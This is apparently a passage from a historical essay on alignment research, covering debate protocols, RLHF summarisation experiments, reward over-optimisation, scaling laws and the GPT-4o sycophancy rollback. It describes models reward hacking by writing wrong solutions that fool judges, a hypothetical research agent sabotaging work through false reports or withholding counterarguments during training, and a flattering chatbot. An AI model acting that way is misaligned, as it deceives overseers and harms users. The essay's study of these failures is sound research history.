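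*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the short path by changing Bob's job. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she has hidden a flaw that she cannot locate herself, Bob can doubt many parts at once, and she has no reliable way to show that any particular doubt is unreasonable. She loses on average, and Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than she does.

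Bob could use the same doubts against an honest Alice, so the method accepts only what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of the parts. For example, a programmer might make a stable argument for some code by citing many overlapping tests, none of which is decisive. A correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, could lose. The method rejects all unstable arguments because its rules provide no way to distinguish true ones from false ones. This is safe but limits what debate can be used for, and many of the honest physics arguments of 2020 would probably fail. Three of the co-authors later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

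*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave simpler rules for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 90 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so she is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. Ten picks would catch her about 94% of the time. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

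Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and the guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on these problems as long as they treat human judgment as a black box, using only its answers to questions. To go further, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge, which Irving and Askell had wanted social scientists to study.

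The UK AI Security Institute has worked out what else would have to be true. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to show four things:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
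2. An agent that is good at the game is honest in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps it that way while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The first is difficult because a model might avoid some winning strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues also assumed that human judgments are reliable enough and that a model gains nothing from arguments with hidden flaws. They relied on the prover-estimator rules for the gains assumption. They wrote that nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind.

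The plan in the 2025 sketch is much narrower than the original one. Irving and his co-authors wanted debate to teach AI systems complex human goals and preferences. The sketch covers research questions in an isolated data centre and leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

### Tests with real language models

Language models became good enough to debate in the early 2020s, and tests of the method gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main tests. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. Later experiments found that debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In the successful experiments, as in the one with digits,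 the debaters had more information than the judge but did not necessarily reason better.

In most of these tests, the debaters did not learn from winning or losing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the judge decided, and got a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

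Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the first copy reply to the critique made up for this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested the related question of whether debate helps a weaker judge give better labels to a stronger model's answers, and its results also favoured debate.

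One detail in the DeepMind experiments counts against the central claim of 2018. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and almost always won, because the judge favoured length. It was easier to attack a correct solution than to defend it. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but ruled out critiques that need more room. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, it is probably normal for debate training to teach models to fool the judge. They also discuss another experiment from 2026, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

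Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Each participant chose between two statements on an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. There was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%) in a comparison group that heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for either answer.

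This is some of the best evidence so far that debate can correct people who begin with the wrong belief, the case that worried Irving and his co-authors. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, and even with the improvement, judges remained far below the 90% that OpenAI wanted in 2019. The 507 participants were also split across five experiments. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, they improved from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

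Weaker AI models did not consistently benefit as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. This affects how much human judging debate would require, because the 2018 plan was for trained models to decide most debates in place of people.

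## Human comparisons applied to language models (2019–2020)

Debate and amplification need models that can read a question and reason about it in words. By the end of 2018 the group had published results of human feedback only for games and simulated robots. Its automated debates had used only pictures of digits, although people had played the debaters in a few informal trials. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said the group had used images because they were easier. He thought language mattered more, since people use it to discuss abstract ideas and subtle moral ones. He did not expect long debates from the models of the time. He said they could start with an answer and one objection, such as pointing to a phrase in the answer that looked wrong.

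The move to language took longer than Christiano had planned. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, was not yet out. Christiano recalls that the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He still hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving joined OpenAI in the same months and was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to try these methods. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune them, while colleagues were building GPT-2.

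### Happy stories and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the team's first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a book excerpt for a sentence or so in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts.

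The method was close to that of 2017, but labellers picked the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, so they had to read the excerpt or article only once for every four outputs. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a score. It therefore started with much of what the language model had already learned about language, an advantage that the reward models for Atari games lacked.

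The model learned style easily. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a model to score well on an existing classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, which served as an automatic measure of positive feeling. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases.

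Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers slightly preferred a rule that copied the first three sentences of every text, choosing its summaries over the trained model's in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news ones.

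The model copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". But the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the human feedback may not have caused this selectivity.

Copied sentences are nearly always true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each data set and found that 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, and the errors often came from swapping names or running unrelated sentences together. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying was a safe way to satisfy them.

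Labellers preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether the sentences appeared in the text, because that is quick. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only around 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

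The training procedure made poor judging harder to catch. The system kept collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model while the policy learned, as in 2017, when fresh comparisons had stopped the Pong agent from playing endless rallies. With hired labellers, a careless worker's answers might already have shaped the reward model by the time anyone noticed. The team decided to collect future comparisons in separate batches, with time to check each batch.

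### The penalty for drifting

A language model trained only to raise its score soon stops writing language. When the researchers tried this on the book excerpts with an automatic reward for positive feeling, the model produced exclamation marks and strings such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [ *π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*) ]

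Here *x* is the text the model receives, *y* is the text it writes, and *r* is the reward model's score. The term *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training would write *y*, and *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model would. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model can write either of two 40-word summaries. In the first, which is plainly written, each word is 1.2 times as likely under the trained model as under the original, so the whole summary is about 1,500 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 7.3. The second summary is full of strange phrases that the reward model scores highly. Each of its words is five times as likely as under the original model, so the whole summary is about 10<sup>28</sup> times as likely, and the logarithm is 64.4.

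| | Reward model's score | Penalty if *β* = 0.05 | Final reward if *β* = 0.05 | Final reward if *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 2.0 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.93 |
| Odd summary | 4.0 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 3.36 |

The odd summary scores higher under the weaker penalty, but the stronger penalty puts the plain summary ahead. The researchers measured how far the model had drifted using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over everything the trained model writes.

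The penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge. It also discourages the model from giving nearly the same answer every time. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only the style, the penalty also kept the text coherent.

The penalty also explains a strange result of the project. While tidying their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people liked least. This would normally have produced harmless gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still stayed close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

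They suggested giving labellers something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. That would have worked here, since anybody could see that the text was terrible. The accident is still a warning about the method, because a reward model that has learned what people want has also learned what they most dislike, and one wrong sign can train a model to pursue what they dislike.

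### Training the labellers

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), concentrated on one task, summarising Reddit posts, and on the quality of the human judgments. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The rest of the training followed the 2019 method, with the penalty at *β* = 0.05, except that labellers compared two summaries at a time.

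The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves and discussing their disagreements. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and gave them paid training that explained which summaries the researchers had preferred and why. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they could have missed if they had read the post first. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

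This seems to have worked. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some comparisons were hard, and one labeller's answer was about as good as one researcher's. When researchers had discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Perhaps each had noticed things the other had missed, or perhaps they had just persuaded each other.

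The copying problem also went away. On Reddit posts, summaries made by copying sentences now did badly with labellers, and the larger trained model shared slightly fewer word pairs with the original post than a model trained only by imitation did.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both. Part of its success came from writing longer summaries, but it still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had learned only from Reddit and its summaries were about half as long.

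These results are much stronger than those of 2019, and they support the claim that human comparisons can teach something that imitation misses. Imitation treats every word of the example as equally important, so training penalizes an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym. But the comparison with imitation is not quite fair, because the Reddit users who wrote the example summaries had no training or supervision. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have their labellers spend as much time writing good examples for a model to imitate as they spent comparing summaries, so nobody knows how much of the advantage came from comparisons and how much from careful paid work.

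Collecting the comparisons for that work took thousands of hours, or at least a minute or two per comparison, while comparing a pair of video clips in 2017 took three to five seconds. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. Christiano had set out in 2017 to show that learning from human judgments was practical. It was practical for summaries for a company like OpenAI, but the time per judgment had already risen at least twentyfold, even on a task that any careful reader can do.

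### When a higher score means a worse summary

The reward model only estimates what people prefer, so the researchers tested how far they could push a policy towards higher scores before the estimate failed. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

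Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores meant worse summaries. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The most heavily trained policy wrote in odd phrases that it reused across posts. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summary about a landlord with a broken fridge to repair also used "stubbornly postponees". Many of the summaries ended by begging the reader for help, usually with misspellings. They still gave a rough idea of the post. The reward model had probably learned to favor mentions of an obstacle and closing requests for advice, since good summaries of Reddit posts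 often include them.

The final reward models did well on ordinary summaries. On news articles, the larger one agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. A policy trained to get high scores will find and exaggerate weaknesses like this, so a reward model that matches human judges on typical summaries can still misjudge the summaries that training eventually produces.

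Measuring the effect properly takes far more judgments than anyone wants to pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers could look up the "true" score of any output. One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

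gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the gain rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls, and is back to zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that point the optimised answers are worse than the original model's. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is slightly different, with *b* log *d* in place of *bd*, but the curve also rises and then falls.

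Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. In the example, halving *b* moves the peak to *d* = 10 and doubles its height, so developers with a better reward model can train for longer and gain more. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

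The penalty was less useful than the 2019 and 2020 papers suggest. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given amount of drift, it made no measurable difference to the true reward and acted much like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their settings.

### Does the method scale?

The 2020 experiment came close to running Christiano's test of scalability, in which the system always picks the highest-scoring output, and the method failed. In practice, the method works because developers limit how strongly they optimize the policy for reward.

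The researchers reported this openly and had several answers. One was that optimising ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, gave worse results. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. Policies that optimised it peaked sooner, and labellers liked their best summaries much less. They could also repeat the process, with people comparing the strange new summaries so that a new reward model could learn to reject them. Better reward models would also help. In the 2020 experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

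This last answer fits the group's general outlook well, because it means that progress in language models also improves the supervision. The returns from extra human judgments are less encouraging. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a policy can gain from *M* comparisons if its KL divergence from the original model may not exceed *K*. The best possible gain is roughly proportional to

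√ min(log *M*, *K*)

The safe amount of drift therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the maximum gain grows only with the square root of that drift. Going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise the maximum gain by about 10%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about other answers. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, which ought to make the formula too pessimistic. But the formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, so the diminishing returns are probably real.

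All of this concerns a reward model that incorrectly predicts what people prefer. The copied summaries of 2019 were more like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the reward model had learned the labellers' preferences correctly but the labellers preferred the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments cannot detect this kind of error, since they use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as correct. They also did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and thought the pattern might not hold for policies that could.

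OpenAI fixed the copying problem by training the labellers, which was possible only because the researchers could read a Reddit post and judge the summary themselves. They might not be able to judge a proof or a long program reliably enough to check the labellers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in such tasks, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate the work, as in amplification. They regarded summarisation as preparation for this. That was reasonable, since amplification and debate would both need a reward model or something like it, and over-optimisation would spoil those methods too.

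### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because of a similar failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

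The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 summarisation paper who had since left OpenAI, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

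Much like the labellers of 2019, the users who pressed the buttons gave quick, honest reactions to what was in front of them, and those reactions rewarded something that was not good for them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, but having more judges does not help when they share a weakness.

OpenAI also had people who could have done what the researchers did in 2020. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

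## Building larger language models as safety work

The models that Irving's and Christiano's teams fine-tuned existed because other people at OpenAI were making language models bigger. Several of those people later founded Anthropic, and they now describe the scaling as partly safety work. In a conversation between the founders that Anthropic published, Amodei says the whole reason for scaling up was that the existing models "weren't smart enough" to train with human feedback. Olah says the scaling work came from the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, whose members also thought forecasting AI trends would make people take them and safety seriously.

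One of the founders also recalls that people often worried in those years that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. An agent trained only on Atari screens has no way to learn either, while a model that predicts human writing has to pick up some of what people take for granted.

The founders have a commercial interest in this version of events because their company sells access to large language models, but some of the evidence for it predates the company.

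### What Amodei wanted from GPT-2

According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, Alec Radford's GPT-1 got very little attention, but it led OpenAI to give Radford more computing power. Amodei's safety researchers had taught a simulated robot to do backflips and wanted to move on to something less artificial. GPT-1 looked promising but was too limited. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model people could give feedback to, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Radford therefore collected more varied text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models.

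That 2019 remark is the best evidence for Amodei's later account, because he made it at least a year before he left to start Anthropic. It also fits Christiano's attempt in 2017 to apply human feedback to language.

The result was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way, although nobody had trained it to do so. One of Anthropic's founders remembers sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it actually worked. OpenAI held back the full model for about nine months because it was worried about this sort of misuse.

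Amodei described the relation between scaling and safety more carefully in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said the people who left OpenAI with him believed in alignment as well as scaling, because compute alone does not specify what a model's values should be. On this view, scaling was supposed to produce a model worth aligning, but aligning it would still take separate work.

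### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed how regular the improvement was in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss on a test text made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures of 2026 measure the same thing on different text.

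The researchers trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had plenty of data and trained for long enough, its loss depended on the number of parameters *N* according to a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

Here *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>, which depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Increasing the number of parameters, *N*, tenfold multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84, which is a reduction of about 16% whatever the starting size.

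| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

The last column, e<sup>−*L*</sup>, is a kind of average. The last two rows extend the formula beyond the models Kaplan and his co-authors had trained. The model in each row costs far more than the one before it and reduces the loss by less. To halve the loss by adding parameters alone, a developer would need about 9,000 times as many.

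The loss followed similar laws for data and compute. Ten times as much data cut it by about 20%, and ten times as much compute, spent in the best way, cut it by about 11%. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. This was good evidence for the view in Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" memo that clever design matters less than quantity.

Nobody had proven why the loss fell smoothly as networks grew. Amodei offered Fridman a guess, which he called pure speculation. Language has a few common patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and a long tail of rarer ones, such as how the themes of a paragraph fit together. He suggested that a small network learns only the common ones. If the rest become gradually rarer, each increase in size lets the network learn a few more of them, and the loss falls smoothly.

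The laws also told developers how to spend their money. With ten times the compute, they should make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. (DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that it gave too little weight to data.)

### Forecasting as a way to be heard

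Other evidence from the time supports Olah's claim about forecasting. Irving's 2019 slide listed Foresight among OpenAI's safety teams, and OpenAI ended its 2018 analysis of training compute by arguing for more safety work. In a May 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez, who was on the Foresight team, said he hoped rigorous measurements would give the often abstract debates about the future of AI a firmer basis.

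The scaling-laws paper is weaker evidence. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Christiano, Olah and Hernandez for discussions and comments, but did not mention safety in their introduction or discussion. They concluded that larger models would continue to perform better, and they suggested ways to train big networks faster. These results could help someone warn a government or build a bigger model than OpenAI's.

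The scaling laws were also seriously limited as a warning, because they predicted a model's loss but not what a model with that loss could do. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies produced it. A government that wants to prepare for dangerous abilities mostly needs to know which abilities to expect.

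"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that the trends would eventually break down, because text is never completely predictable. It roughly estimated that this would happen at or before a trillion parameters, which it described as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a sixth of that number.

### Why GPT-3 was so large

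In Hao's account, OpenAI had several motives for building GPT-3 that had little to do with human feedback. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the one important person at Microsoft who still doubted the company should invest in OpenAI. OpenAI's video-game agents and robotic hand had not excited him, and he wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. The demonstration won him over just enough for the deal to go through.

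Microsoft's investment was to include a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best graphics chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for a single model, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually because that would be more predictable.

OpenAI had just warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous, and a bigger model could be more so. Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would be ahead of less careful developers and have time to make the model safe. This safety argument was different from the need for a model that could learn from feedback.

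Others supported the plan for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep improving with size. Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever may have been the first person to hold such a view. Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted the boldest attempt possible. The robotics team's slow and expensive progress also made language work look better by comparison.

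Hao's February 2020 profile of OpenAI, quoted in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, drew on nearly three dozen interviews. It portrayed a company whose competitiveness and growing need for money were wearing away its founding ideals.

So Amodei exaggerated when he called safety the "whole reason." It did motivate him and some of his team, but OpenAI would not have spent so much on GPT-3 if the plan had appealed only to them.

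### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether a large enough model, GPT-3, could learn a task from its input alone. Suppose a shop gives GPT-3 ten customer emails, each followed by "complaint" or "not a complaint", then an eleventh with no label. GPT-3 continues the text, and the most likely continuation is the missing label. The model's parameters stay the same, and it can correct grammar or translate French if the input contains examples of those tasks instead.

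On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example, and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in its input. The last score was higher than those of the best models that had been fine-tuned for those questions and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, calls the model functionally similar to GPT-2. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters and was trained on about 14 times as much text. Participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from scale, and several expected this to continue. One compared the work to experiments with large particle accelerators because it needed so many people with different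 skills. Training was also so expensive that OpenAI could not afford to repeat it after a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data.

Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to reach a limit, because it treats every word as equally important and because a useful assistant has to pursue goals. Among other remedies, they suggested learning the objective from human feedback, as in the 2019 fine-tuning experiments. Daniel Ziegler, the first author of that work, was also one of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors.

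But human feedback did not need a model as large as GPT-3. In the same year, Christiano's team used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. Amodei's explanation therefore fits the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 much better than the step to GPT-3.

Debate and amplification needed larger language models, and even GPT-3 was not enough. Even when given examples, it did little better than chance on a test of whether one sentence implies another. A debater has to make this judgment constantly, to tell whether an opponent's conclusion follows from the evidence.

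In a comment below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano has since written that he expected debate and splitting up questions to start giving interesting results with "curie-sized models", and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Curie was a medium-sized version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to, and outsiders generally estimate that it had about 6.7 billion parameters. A model a hundred times larger would have 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the full GPT-3.

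Christiano considers this the best argument that his work on human feedback achieved little. If the methods that build on human feedback only started to work after GPT-3, safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop it and meanwhile studied methods that suit smaller models. The concession matters because the early work was mainly meant to prepare for those later methods. The remaining argument for starting early is mostly that it gave researchers practical experience. Christiano thinks critics such as Yudkowsky often dismiss a plan as too complicated because they have never had to get a complicated system working one small step at a time.

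### What human feedback did to the AI race

Some people in the safety community think the early work was harmful, because it made language models useful enough to sell and so brought dangerous AI closer.

Christiano replies that researchers had to try the simplest method before harder ones. He also argues that other people would have developed training with human feedback anyway, since it becomes easier and more valuable as models improve. His team did it before it mattered much commercially. He adds that few people work on safety and they are not trying to speed AI up, so any progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total.

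He guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimates that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which would bring powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

One commenter on the post, which appeared within a few months of ChatGPT's release, found this hard to believe. Christiano calls the commenter only Oliver, but he is almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback.

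Habryka and Christiano argued at first about whether $10 billion was absurdly high, but this was mostly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, and put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5% on that total.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner human-level AI would arrive. Christiano calculated that an increase of that size might bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment does, and so would speed it up perhaps three to five times as much. He also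 allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

These figures describe the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. If human feedback accounts for half of that effect, Habryka's estimate for human feedback alone is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's would be much lower, because he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because anybody could easily use it and few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

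Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 gives some evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but little about what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning on a reward model. It trained the older text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, so that model had learned from human judgments too. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the newer model was a real but modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that it might also have had different pretraining.

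Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as another test. It behaved so badly towards users in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable", and Microsoft had apparently trained it without reinforcement learning. Another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 did not. A third guessed that reinforcement learning improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to help it avoid terrible ones. This seems plausible, and it supports Habryka's view, because a large company will not release a chatbot that might insult its customers.

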